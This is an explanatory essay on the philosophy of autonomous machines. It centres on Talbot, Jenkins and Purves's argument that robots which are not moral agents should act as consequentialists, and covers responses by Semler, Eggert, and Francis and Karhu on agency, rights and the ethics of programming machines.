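# Brian Talbot on what autonomous machines ought to do and what designers ought to build

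## What did Talbot and his co-authors ask, and what does "ought" mean here?

"When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" is a 2017 chapter in moral philosophy by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves. They ask whether a robot should ever do something that would be wrong for a person to do. The question matters most for autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose their actions without direct human control at the time, such as a car that swerves with nobody steering or a weapon that picks its own target.

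In their abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Talbot and his co-authors argue that robots are probably not moral agents (beings to which moral requirements apply). On their view, rules such as the one against killing an innocent person therefore do not bind robots, and robots should do whatever has the best outcome, even if people should not. They add that it does not follow that people may build such robots. Their claim about agency rests on a claim about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the link between moral agency and phenomenal consciousness.

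Talbot is the first author, but the subject was closer to his co-authors' earlier work. Jenkins edited the chapter's volume, *Robot Ethics 2.0*, with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, and its publisher, Oxford University Press, lists consequentialism and autonomous weapons among Jenkins's interests. Purves wrote on autonomous weapons before he turned to predictive policing. His University of Florida page lists two talks whose titles roughly match the two halves of the chapter: "Must robots be consequentialists?", given twice in 2015, once at the Naval Postgraduate School, and "Should we design artificial intelligence to have false moral beliefs?", from 2016.

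Talbot teaches at the University of Colorado Boulder and works on ethics, epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) and questions that involve both. Most of his publications are in epistemology. In several of them he asks why a given norm should apply to a given case at all, a question that also matters for robots. In "Epistemic Repugnance Four Ways" (2020) he argued that beliefs about some topics have at most infinitesimal epistemic value, which makes it hard to explain why epistemic norms apply to them. In *The End of Epistemology As We Know It* (2024) he went further and called for replacing the norms that philosophers usually study, arguing that they do not matter enough.

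### Killing one to save five

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. The two views disagree about whether a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor whose organs would save five patients who will otherwise die. Suppose that nobody would ever find out, so no one loses trust in hospitals, and that all six people have equally good lives ahead of them. Five survivors are better than one, so a consequentialist has to conclude that the surgeon should kill the visitor. A deontologist can agree that this would be the better outcome and still hold that the killing is wrong.

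Deontologists think the surgeon faces a deontological constraint, which is a moral rule against a kind of act, here killing one person to save others. Suppose five murderers are about to kill five people, and the surgeon can stop them only by killing the visitor. A heavy penalty on each killing would favor killing the visitor, since fewer killings would happen, but a constraint still forbids it. Many deontologists think a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake, perhaps a million lives, but not to save five. If Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right, a robot in the surgeon's place would face no such constraint, even if every human surgeon does.

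Philosophers can "consequentialize" a deontological theory by building a theory that gives the same verdicts but explains them by the value of outcomes. One way is to count a killing that I commit as worse, from my standpoint, than five killings that other people commit. Talbot's 2021 paper "Why Impossible Options Are Better" is about doing this for moral dilemmas. A robot that ranked outcomes this way would spare the visitor and still formally count as a consequentialist. So the thesis that robots should be consequentialists differs from ordinary morality only if the value of an outcome does not depend on who brought it about. Most people understand consequentialism in this sense, and it is the sense that matters for the robots.

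### The doctor and the three drugs

"The best outcome" could mean the outcome that will in fact be best, or the one that looks best given the available information. Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gave the now-standard example for distinguishing the two. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

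Some illustrative numbers, which are not Jackson's, make the structure plain. Let partial relief be worth 60, a full cure 100 and death -1,000.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 100 | -1,000 | -450 |
| C | -1,000 | 100 | -450 |

The expected value of a drug is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For B and C that is half of 100 plus half of -1,000, or -450.

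What Jill objectively ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not, so she objectively ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure. She subjectively ought to give A, because that is what she should do given her own beliefs or evidence. Almost everyone who hears the case agrees that a doctor who gave B would be reckless, even if B turned out to be the cure.

What Jill subjectively ought to do can differ from her best guess at what she objectively ought to do, as the drug case shows. She knows that A is not objectively best and that B and C each have an even chance of being best. If she tried to maximise her chance of doing what she objectively ought, she would pick B or C and run a 50 per cent risk of killing her patient to treat a rash. On these numbers, B would be a better bet than A only if she were more than 96 per cent sure that B was the cure.

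The objective ought still has a use. Jill has a better option but doesn't know which one it is, and that makes a laboratory test worth ordering. If the test could tell her which drug was the cure, she could count on a result worth 100 instead of 60, so it would be worth up to 40 to her.

"Beliefs or evidence" also covers two standards that can conflict. Suppose Jill has convinced herself that B is the cure, although every report on her desk supports A. She ought to give B according to her beliefs, but A according to her evidence. The difference is small for most purposes, but not when a machine has good sensor data and a bad model of what the data mean.

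Jackson wanted to defend consequentialism against the complaint that it leaves no room for favouring one's friends and family. He replied that people predict the effects of their acts better when those acts affect a small and familiar group, so a person who aims at good outcomes will often do best by looking after the people she knows. This reply depends on a human limitation, so it would not justify a machine in favouring its owner if the machine could predict effects on strangers equally well.

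### Obligations that nobody can fulfil

Some philosophers think the drug case is a problem for the objective ought altogether. They start from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that a person is morally obligated to do something only if she can do it. Jill can hand over B or C, and one of them would cure her patient, but she can't set out to cure him and succeed except by luck. Similarly, a person who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to every correct number, but in an ordinary sense she can't open the safe.

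Frances Howard-Snyder used a thought experiment to argue against objective consequentialism, which Vuko Andrić (2016) defines, roughly, as the doctrine that a person ought always to choose the act that will actually turn out best. If ignorance can make you unable to do the best act, and "ought" implies "can", then the doctrine is false. Erik Carlson raised two objections to her argument, and much of the dispute is about what counts as being able to do something. A defender of the doctrine could also reject the principle that "ought" implies "can".

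Talbot argued for giving up "ought implies can" in a 2016 paper in *Ergo*. The paper is not about machines. Its title comes from his claim that the best argument for the principle works better as an argument against it. According to that argument, obligations must be able to guide action, and an obligation that a person cannot fulfil is unable to guide her action, so nobody has such obligations. Talbot agreed that obligations must be able to guide action, but argued that obligations we cannot fulfil can still do so. He also argued that theories which reject "ought implies can" guide action better, so the requirement of guidance counts against the principle.

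A debtor illustrates the idea, though the example is not Talbot's. A man owes 1,000 and has 400. If his obligation to repay 1,000 disappeared when he became unable to meet it, it would be hard to say why he should hand over the 400, ask for time to find the rest and apologise. The natural explanation is that he still owes the whole sum and that this debt guides what he does, even though he cannot pay it. A defender of the principle can fairly reply that the man has a different obligation, to repay as much as he can, which he is able to fulfil. The defender can also distinguish guiding an attempt from guiding the act itself, and say that the debt might give the man something to aim at without obliging him to achieve it.

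Even if Talbot is right about guidance, the principle may have other support. Darren Bradley (2024) quotes Talbot's complaint that many who endorse the principle do not really argue for it and mostly answer objections. Bradley agrees that arguments for it are surprisingly few, but he discusses some other than the one from guidance, including one that starts from the intuition that inability is an excuse. That intuition seems to count against the principle as well as for it, because people usually need an excuse only when they fail to do something they ought to have done.

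This debate and the one about robots both concern when obligations lapse, but the reasons are different. A robot may be perfectly able to refrain from killing the visitor in the surgeon's waiting room, but Talbot, Jenkins and Purves exempt it from the constraint because it is not a moral agent.

### Standards and methods

Objective and subjective oughts differ in the information they take into account. A separate distinction is between a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right or wrong, and a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose an act. The method need not mention the standard.

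R. Eugene Bales made this distinction in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971). Critics had complained that nobody could work out all the consequences of every option before acting. Bales replied that this was an objection to a decision procedure, but utilitarians could offer their theory as an account of what makes acts right. Such an account could be true even if people did badly whenever they tried to calculate with it.

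Peter Railton took the thought further in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In one of his examples, Juan pays for an extra trip to see his wife, who lives in another city and is feeling low, with money that could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. By a consequentialist criterion, the trip is quite possibly wrong. But a man who weighed every visit to his wife against a well might be a worse husband and do less good over his lifetime. A consequentialist can therefore approve of Juan being the kind of person who takes the trip, and can have consequentialist reasons not to make such decisions by comparing consequences.

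This move has a drawback. In *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, Väyrynen considers the norm that, other things being roughly equal, ethical theories are better to the extent that they give adequate moral guidance. A theory that supplied a criterion but no usable method would do poorly by that norm. Väyrynen traces the norm's force to certain forms of autonomy and fairness, and thinks this explains more than the principle that "ought" implies "can" does. If so, the norm may not have much force for a machine, which, according to the chapter, is not a moral agent.

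Bales, Railton and Jackson were all writing about people. If moral requirements apply only to moral agents, and robots are not moral agents, then "robots should be consequentialists" cannot state a moral requirement on robots. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Robot Ethics 2.0* gives the thesis as "a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist", which applies the "ought" to the theory people use to assess the machine, not to the machine itself. That seems the safer reading, because people can rank a robot's actions by their results, as they can rank the damage from two floods, without supposing that the robot or the flood has duties. "The robot ought to do X" then means something like "X is the best thing for the robot to do", which leaves open who, if anyone, would be at fault if it did something else.

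Both distinctions still apply to this thin sense of "ought". Given all the facts, a robot in Jill's place ought to dispense the cure, whichever drug that is, but given only the data it has, it ought to dispense A. A robot that followed the fixed rule "never treat a non-fatal complaint with a drug that might kill" would also dispense A. It would then do what it subjectively ought to do by a consequentialist standard, even though it never estimates the value of anything.

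## Why would moral rules that bind people not bind a robot?

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think that a robot in the surgeon's place would be free of the constraint that stops the surgeon from killing the visitor. Their abstract on PhilPeople gives the steps of the argument:

1. Robots are not phenomenally conscious.
2. A robot that is not phenomenally conscious probably lacks the mental capacities that agency requires.
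3. Deontological requirements apply only to moral agents.
4. So deontological requirements probably do not apply to robots.
5. So robots should act as consequentialists, even if consequentialism is false.

Talbot and his coauthors claim only that if robots are not conscious, there is "good reason to believe" that they lack the capacities for agency. They don't have to show that no robot could ever have experiences, so someone who expects conscious robots one day can still accept the argument for the machines in today's warehouses. The argument is harder to apply to a robot whose consciousness is in doubt, and The Philosophers' Magazine counts deciding how to treat such robots as part of the puzzle.

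According to Semler, the chapter holds that robots without consciousness cannot make moral decisions or act for reasons. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, but it does not act for a reason, since it does not take the cold as a point in favour of heating the room. Semler complains that the chapter never explains why only a conscious being could take something as a point in favour of an action.

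In the abstract of a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser propose that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment and that even a sophisticated robot could not replicate it. Such judgment may require, for example, the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* rejects this as an outdated picture of AI, because machines now learn from data, and cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. AlphaGo shows that a machine can perform well where nobody could write down the rules for good play, but moral choices lack the clear winner that a program can learn from in every game of Go. Semler makes a more basic objection, that if nobody can reduce morality to rules, the problem lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

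The least controversial premise is that deontological requirements apply only to moral agents. Semler (2025) defends a similar claim in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, using the example of a lion. Unlike a patch of ice that injures a pedestrian, a lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but it has no idea of wrongness, so nobody expects it to obey a rule against killing.

### Exemption is not ignorance

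According to the chapter, some moral rules that bind people would not bind robots even if both knew everything. So the robot's exemption has a different source from the gap between the objective and subjective oughts, which arises because an agent may lack information.

A variant of the surgeon's case shows both contrasts. Suppose the five transplants will either all succeed or all fail. They would in fact succeed, but based on the available tests, the chance of success is only 10 per cent. On that evidence, killing the visitor would take one life and save half a life on average (5 × 0.1).

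| Who decides | Given all the facts | Given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human surgeon, under a constraint | Spare the visitor | Spare the visitor |
| Robot, under no constraint | Kill the visitor | Spare the visitor |

Given the evidence, the human and the robot ought to do the same thing, but for different reasons. The robot ought to spare the visitor because the chance of success is low, and this would change if that chance rose above 20 per cent. A higher chance of success would not change what the human ought to do unless far more lives were at stake.

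### What "should" means for something without duties

The last step of the argument looks like the weakest. If a robot is not a moral agent, neither consequentialist nor deontological requirements would seem to bind it. The premises then support only the conclusion that nothing a robot does is right or wrong, not that robots should be consequentialists.

Perhaps the "should" is about a machine's function rather than morality. Semler points out that when people say a malfunctioning computer is "doing the wrong thing", they mean that it is not performing its function. But a machine's function depends on its makers, so this sense of "should" gives no general support to consequentialism. If the makers built a surgical robot never to kill a patient, it would be malfunctioning when it killed the visitor, however many people it saved.

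Talbot and his co-authors cannot mean the sentence as an instruction to people to build consequentialist robots, because they also argue that building them may be wrong. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* does describe a view about what people should do. On that view, robots may soon make the kind of decisions that have deep moral importance when humans make them, so we need to do more than put external controls on them.

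On the remaining and most charitable reading, we only rank a robot's actions by their results, and it would be best if the robot killed the visitor. Semler separates judgments about better and worse from judgments about right and wrong. A world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy ones, however either came about, but only an agent can do wrong by bringing about the unhappy one. The abstract fits this reading because its claim is only that "deontological evaluations" do not apply to robots' actions. The chapter's title is then a little loose, since the robot would do what is wrong for a person without itself doing anything wrong.

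The conclusion has a consequence that many deontologists will dislike, even though on this reading it can sound trivial, since it would obviously be best if robots did what is best. A deontologist who watches the robot approach the visitor probably wants it to stop. If she agrees that five survivors are a better outcome than one, and that the constraint does not apply to the robot, she needs some other reason to want it to stop.

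She could say that a killing by a machine is a worse event than a death from organ failure. To change the verdict, she would have to count the killing as more than five times as bad. Even that would not restore the constraint, as the case of the five murderers shows.

### A dilemma about conscious machines

Two of the chapter's authors, Jenkins and Purves, had considered both conscious and unconscious robots a year earlier in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016). They first worry that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. This is less of a concern as robots become more robustly intelligent, but such robots might have moral standing, which means that how people treat them would matter for their own sake. It would then be troubling to create them to do our bidding. Jenkins and Purves conclude that it will be seriously difficult to program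 AI, conscious or not, to make moral decisions reliably.

The chapter makes unconscious robots seem an easier case. If a robot does not have to judge as a good person would, its lack of empathy matters only when it leads to worse results, though that could still be often. A care robot that cannot tell a frightened patient from a stubborn one will misjudge which outcome is better, whatever moral theory its makers prefer.

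The chapter assumes that robots are not conscious, so its argument does not show that conscious robots would be exempt from the moral rules that bind people. Consciousness alone would not make a robot a moral agent, since many animals presumably have experiences but no duties. But a conscious robot that also had the other capacities needed for agency would face the same constraint as the surgeon, and its makers might owe it something.

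### Could a robot be a moral agent without experiences?

Semler thinks it is a mistake to link agency to consciousness. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, meaning roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler grants that this requires information to be available for memory and reasoning, but denies that it requires experience. One of her test cases is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing, even when it screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove.

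She goes through the capacities that moral agency seems to need, starting with action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desire is a harder case because wanting something often comes with a feeling. But a person can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular, and a popular account defines desire by its role in producing action.

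A moral agent also needs the concepts used in moral reasoning, including the concept of pain. An unconscious robot could not know what pain feels like. Semler replies that nobody fully possesses any concept, and that a robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour. She thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

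The philosopher Rodogno disagrees, and compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that detects the frequencies of light. She could learn a lot about red, but Rodogno thinks she would miss its connections with moods and so would not fully grasp the concept. Semler finds it implausible that the blind person lacks the concept altogether. A blind person can still learn that blue makes people calm, and even why.

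The next requirement is responsiveness to moral reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slow one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to recognize that the quick route would injure someone, count that against taking it, and be able to change his plans because of it. A machine might do all this from a description of the situation. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes decide without such a feeling, or against it, and are just as responsive to reasons when they do. Feelings can also mislead people, as fear does in war.

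Semler's case is weakest on moral understanding, which involves grasping why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to similar cases. She argues that this takes reasoning, not feeling. People understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. But those people have all felt some kind of pain, and Véliz could say that they understand the octopus's pain only because they have. Semler admits that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is somewhat speculative. She asks her opponents to explain what feeling a little pain adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

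The chapter needs good reason to think that unconscious robots lack the capacities for agency, so it is fair to ask for one. If action, moral concepts and responsiveness to reasons are all possible without conscious experience, that reason has to come mostly from moral understanding, or from a theory that ties responsibility to emotions. Semler accepts that people who hold such theories may not find her argument convincing.

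Semler's thesis raises a further problem for the chapter. She distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also deserve blame. A being needs only the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts to act wrongly. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, even if she is too young to be fully responsible for it. If Semler is right, a robot could be bound by the constraint against killing before anyone could fairly blame it for breaking it. Moral understanding, the capacity on which her case is weakest, would be necessary only for blame.

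Semler would still exempt today's machines. She argues in the same thesis that existing AI systems, including large language models, have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She agrees with the chapter that present robots are not moral agents, but for a different reason. The disagreement matters more for future robots, because someone who accepts the chapter's argument would look for signs of experience, while Semler would look for beliefs, desires and moral concepts.

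Consciousness might still matter to which decisions we should leave to machines. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built genuine moral agents that feel nothing. She considers a view she calls Indifference, on which there is never a reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker to an unconscious one. The view has some appeal because there seems to be no reason to prefer either of two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and are both competent moral agents. Preferring a human to an equally capable machine can also look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

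She rejects Indifference because humans feel emotions and have moral standing, while on her account the machines would have neither. She thinks these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships and some forms of responsibility. Her objection doesn't depend on humans making better moral decisions. These machines would also avoid the worry about servitude in Jenkins and Purves's dilemma, because they could make moral decisions but their makers could not mistreat them.

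### Can a machine without duties violate rights?

If the chapter is right and the robot kills the visitor without breaking any rule that applies to it, has anyone violated the visitor's rights? The philosopher Linda Eggert calls the problem "Agency Without Duties". Autonomous systems can decide, with considerable independence from people, whom to harm, yet they have no duties in any conventional sense. On the standard view, my right not to be harmed corresponds to your duty not to harm me, and you violate the right by breaching the duty. It seems to follow that a self-driving car cannot violate the rights of a pedestrian it runs over.

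When a self-driving car harms someone, the people who designed or activated it will often have violated moral rules. Eggert is interested in cases where nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty. For instance, a company might test its car with every reasonable precaution, and the car might still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.

Eggert considers three responses. The Bad Luck Approach treats the pedestrian like someone struck by lightning, who suffers a misfortune but no wrong. Eggert finds this inadequate because a person who has done nothing to lose her right not to be harmed should be able to say that the right was transgressed, and this normally entitles her to compensation. But compensation can be owed even when no one was wronged. A careful owner whose tiger mauls a visitor may well owe him money, even though the tiger had no duty to leave him alone. The Bad Luck Approach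 does not let us say that the pedestrian was wronged.

The Thomsonian Approach gives up the link between rights and duties. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Critics thought this absurd, and Jeff McMahan objected that moral constraints do not apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Eggert sees why the view might look better for autonomous systems, since it would give their victims the stronger claim to compensation that comes with a violated right. But she doubts that anyone can reconcile it with the principle that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints. Doing so would probably require a new category of agent that can violate duties but cannot fulfil them in any meaningful way.

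The Moral Room Approach would have designers make machines act *as though* they had duties. The name adapts John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce sensible replies in Chinese. In the moral version, the person in the room uses a rulebook to produce moral decisions. Eggert objects that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, while aware of the alternatives one is giving up. A moral agent can also recognise the moral features of a new situation and reason about them, and cares about getting the answer right. Eggert thinks the lack of these abilities may be decisive when a court sentences a defendant but hardly matters when a machine sorts recycling.

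Her objection shows that a rulebook would not give the machine duties, but the rulebook might still stop it from killing the visitor in the surgeon's waiting room. If the rulebook failed and the machine killed him, it would be no easier to say who had violated his rights.

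## May a designer build a machine that does what would be wrong for a person?

The people who design a machine are moral agents, even if the machine is not. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves therefore argue that although it might be best for a robot to kill the visitor to save the five patients, it does not follow that anyone may build a robot that would do so, because the constraint against killing still applies to the builder.

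The robot's exemption from moral duties arguably makes its designer's conduct harder to justify. If a dealer sells a gun to a customer who then freely decides to shoot somebody, most of the blame falls on the customer. A robot that is not a moral agent can't share the blame, so its designer is more like a man who wires a shotgun to his front door. Nobody thinks the shotgun's lack of duties makes it permissible for him to kill burglars.

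Yet designing a robot differs from killing someone with it. When the designer finishes her work, she usually doesn't know whether the robot will ever have to choose between one life and five, or who would die if it did.

### Intending a death, foreseeing it and risking it

Many deontologists think it is harder to justify a death that someone intends, as an end or as a means, than one they only foresee as a side effect. The designer of an organ-harvesting robot intends the killing. Her intention is conditional, since she wants the robot to kill only if five patients need organs, but so is that of the man with the shotgun. An engineer who makes a car brake hard for children may foresee that a driver behind will sometimes crash into it and die, but she does not intend that death. It does nothing to save the child, and she would be glad if it never happened.

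Many designers impose only a risk of death, and a constraint may apply differently to risks. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) sets out the chapter's suggestion that the reason to provide a benefit shrinks in proportion to the benefit's probability, but the constraint against imposing a harm might not. It could then be wrong to kill one person to relieve any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches.

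To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a killing counts against an act as heavily as 20 deaths, so that saving five people cannot justify it. Let *q* be the probability that the robot ever faces the choice. If the benefit and the constraint both shrink in proportion to *q*, they are worth 5*q* and 20*q*, and the constraint outweighs the benefit at every probability. But if the constraint shrinks with the square of the probability, to 20*q*², the benefit is greater whenever *q* is below a quarter. A designer whose robot has one chance in 10,000 of facing the choice may then program it to kill, but the surgeon may not kill the visitor in front of her, because her *q* is 1.

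Talbot and his co-authors suggest that programmers of autonomous vehicles may often be justified in ignoring constraints, because respecting rights will very rarely conflict with getting the best result in the situations these vehicles face.

Francis and Karhu are not convinced. They would be surprised if reasons to avoid harming people had a different structure from reasons to benefit them, and they note that such a difference is controversial even among people who think no number of headaches could justify a killing. They also point out that a car company programs many cars. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision and the company sells 100,000 cars, it can expect about ten such collisions, and the chance that there are none is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent.

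The suggestion also has the odd result that 100,000 hobbyists who each programmed one car could ignore the constraint, but a company that installed the same software in 100,000 cars could not. Pedestrians would be in the same danger either way. A defender could reply that the constraint protects individuals and depends on the risk to each pedestrian, which may stay tiny even when the company is almost certain to kill somebody.

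### Programming as giving a machine a disposition

Francis and Karhu have their own reasons for thinking that a designer may sometimes build a machine to do what would be wrong for a person. They argue against the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in that situation. If the thesis were true, a designer would only have to ask what a person should do and program the machine to do the same.

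One argument for the thesis is that we ought to program machines to do what they ought to do, which must be the same as what a person ought to do because the effects that matter are the same. Francis and Karhu reply that talk of what a machine "ought" to do is misleading at best. They cite the chapter and agree with it that today's machines are not moral agents. If "ought" only means that a machine should perform its function, an autonomous weapon ought to fire at an innocent civilian whenever an authorised person sends a valid order to do so, even though no one should send that order.

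Francis and Karhu then consider only what the programmer may do, whereas the chapter also covers what the robot should do.

An engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The car may act on that disposition many times or never. Francis and Karhu think the ethics of programming is therefore closer to the ethics of acquiring a habit or character trait than to the ethics of performing an act.

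### When other people know what the machine will do

A disposition can have effects before anyone acts on it, if other people know about it. Derek Parfit argued that people whose dispositions are visible to others can rationally become disposed to act irrationally. Francis and Karhu apply the idea to a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. The department could program the robots to respond to every kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which would predictably kill the hostages too, and announce that it had done so. Kidnappers would expect to die, so in all likelihood nobody would take hostages. Programming the robots this way may well be permissible, although it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack on an actual kidnapper and his hostages.

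Francis and Karhu make the same point with the example of a device that destroys the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at the country that owns it. Destroying the world would be wrong even after a launch. But they think building the device is almost certainly permissible if rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong, because it would then eliminate the possibility of nuclear war.

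Real designers cannot rely on such certainty. Suppose that a country has 20 kidnappings a year with ten hostages each, and that human negotiators lose an average of one hostage per kidnapping, or 20 a year. The robots would kill all ten hostages every time, so they would have to prevent more than 18 of the 20 kidnappings to save any hostages overall. If even a few kidnappers went ahead because they hadn't heard about the robots or didn't care, more hostages would die than with human negotiators.

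Advance knowledge can also count against programming a machine to do something that would be fine for a person. A bank clerk may hand over the money when a robber threatens a customer, but a bank that publicly programmed its machines to do so would encourage robberies.

A consequentialist can accept all of this, because the public threat may do more good than harm even though killing the hostages at the scene does not. So this objection to the Reduction to Acts Thesis does not depend on deontological constraints, or on the claim that robots are exempt from them.

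### When nobody knows whom the machine will harm

Francis and Karhu's other argument does need a constraint, because it concerns a killing that consequentialists would not think wrong. A medical robot is treating three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, who have the same rare disease and blood types A, B and AB respectively. The disease will progress to the same stage in all three patients, and that stage is equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage kills the two patients whose blood types don't match it and leaves the third unharmed. If the robot gives them a drug, which must go to all three or none, the patient with the matching blood type dies and the other two live.

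| Stage of the disease | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

If a human operator knows that the disease has reached the A stage, giving the drug means knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise have been fine, to save the other two. Most people will balk at that. But if the operator has to decide without knowing the stage, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third, and giving it seems permissible. A programmer who must decide before the disease has progressed doesn't know the stage either, so she may program the robot to give the drug. The robot will know the stage when it acts, and will do what would be wrong for a person with the same knowledge.

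One objection appeals to a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Roughly, if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. The programmer knows that at every possible stage it would be wrong to give the drug, so by this principle she should not arrange for the robot to give it. Francis and Karhu answer that the principle fits badly with other common moral judgments. Most people think we should prevent one death rather than millions of headaches. But delivering millions of aspirins adds traffic, which is bound to kill a few people. Anyone who accepted both the principle and the judgment about headaches would have to stop the deliveries, which few people would seriously do.

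They also offer a direct argument, based on work by Caspar Hare. In it, an operator who does not know the stage has a separate drug for each of the three patients. She should give Ali his drug, since it halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation that greatly improves a patient's chances. The same goes for Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the shared one.

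A critic could accept this for each patient but reject the last step, because all three drugs together are certain to kill somebody, even though any one of them might kill nobody. Francis and Karhu note that a surgeon who operates on enough cancer patients will also eventually lose one, and should keep operating as long as each patient's chances improve so much. That seems a good answer, though the critic could still reply that the surgeon's losses are a misfortune, while one death is built into the robot's program.

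The argument also gives a designer some justification for building the organ-harvesting robot, but it doesn't settle whether she may build it. If six people did not know which five of them would need organs, a policy of killing the sixth would cut each person's risk of death from five sixths to one sixth. Francis and Karhu acknowledge that most people would find such a policy abhorrent. They claim only that an act has some justification when it is in everyone's interest beforehand, and take no stance on whether such an act is always permissible.

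### Can a machine launder a wrongful act?

It may seem suspicious that a person can make a killing permissible by having a machine do it later. Johann Frick proposed a test that rules this out. It applies to procedures with several stages, each involving a voluntary action by an agent or by a stand-in such as a programmed machine. People may adopt such a procedure only if what happens at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. The medical robot fails the test because, when it gives the drug, it kills one identifiable patient to save two.

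Frick supports the test with the case of 100 children who have paraplegia. A doctor could start an automatic process that picks ten of them by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the rest. Frick thinks this would be wrong, even though it might be in every child's interest before the lottery. Francis and Karhu change the case so that a button kills ten children at random at once. Researchers then study the bodies, and none of the children had objected to this. No stage of this process involves sacrificing an identified child for the others, but pressing the button seems just as wrong. Francis and Karhu conclude that the test does not explain what is wrong in either case, and suggest that killing children to use their bodies is especially wrong. If so, a similar explanation could apply to the case of the visitor and his organs.

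They also think the test rests on a category mistake, because once we have asked whether people were justified in programming and deploying a machine, the machine's actions need no further justification. Like the chapter, this argument assumes that machines are not moral agents, since a moral agent would have to justify its own conduct.

A stop button causes a further problem. Suppose a nurse sees on the robot's screen that the disease has reached the A stage, and she can still stop the drug. If she doesn't, she knowingly lets Ali die for the others' sake, so perhaps she ought to press the button. But it would be irrational to program a robot to do something while expecting to stop it. Francis and Karhu prefer to reply by limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override. This limit matters in practice because hospitals have good reasons to want a stop button. Francis and Karhu also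 suggest that a fair decision beforehand might permit people to let the machine carry on, as a fair lottery can permit an unequal division that would otherwise be worse than an equal one.

Francis and Karhu consider replacing the Reduction to Acts Thesis with the view that people may program a machine to behave in some way if and only if a person facing the same pattern of situations may acquire a disposition to behave that way. They leave open whether this view is true. A cruel disposition might be bad for the person who has it, or people's acting wrongly might be bad in itself, and neither concern would apply to a machine.

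### Doubts about morality and about the machine

The programmer could use a blood test to find out which stage the disease had reached, but she can't test which moral theory is true. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim address this problem in "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty", another chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0*. According to their abstract on PhilPeople, they ask how people should program a vehicle when the person with the authority to choose its ethics is morally uncertain, which roughly means knowing all or most of the relevant non-moral facts but not what morality requires. They look for a method of choosing among moral theories rather than defending one.

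*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites Kyle Bogosian's worry that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together. Bogosian also argued that when opinion is so divided, a machine built on any single theory is unlikely to have the right one. He and William MacAskill, co-author of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, have proposed maximising expected choiceworthiness. A designer using this method scores each option by how much each theory favours it, weights the scores by how likely she thinks each theory is to be true, and picks the option with the highest total.

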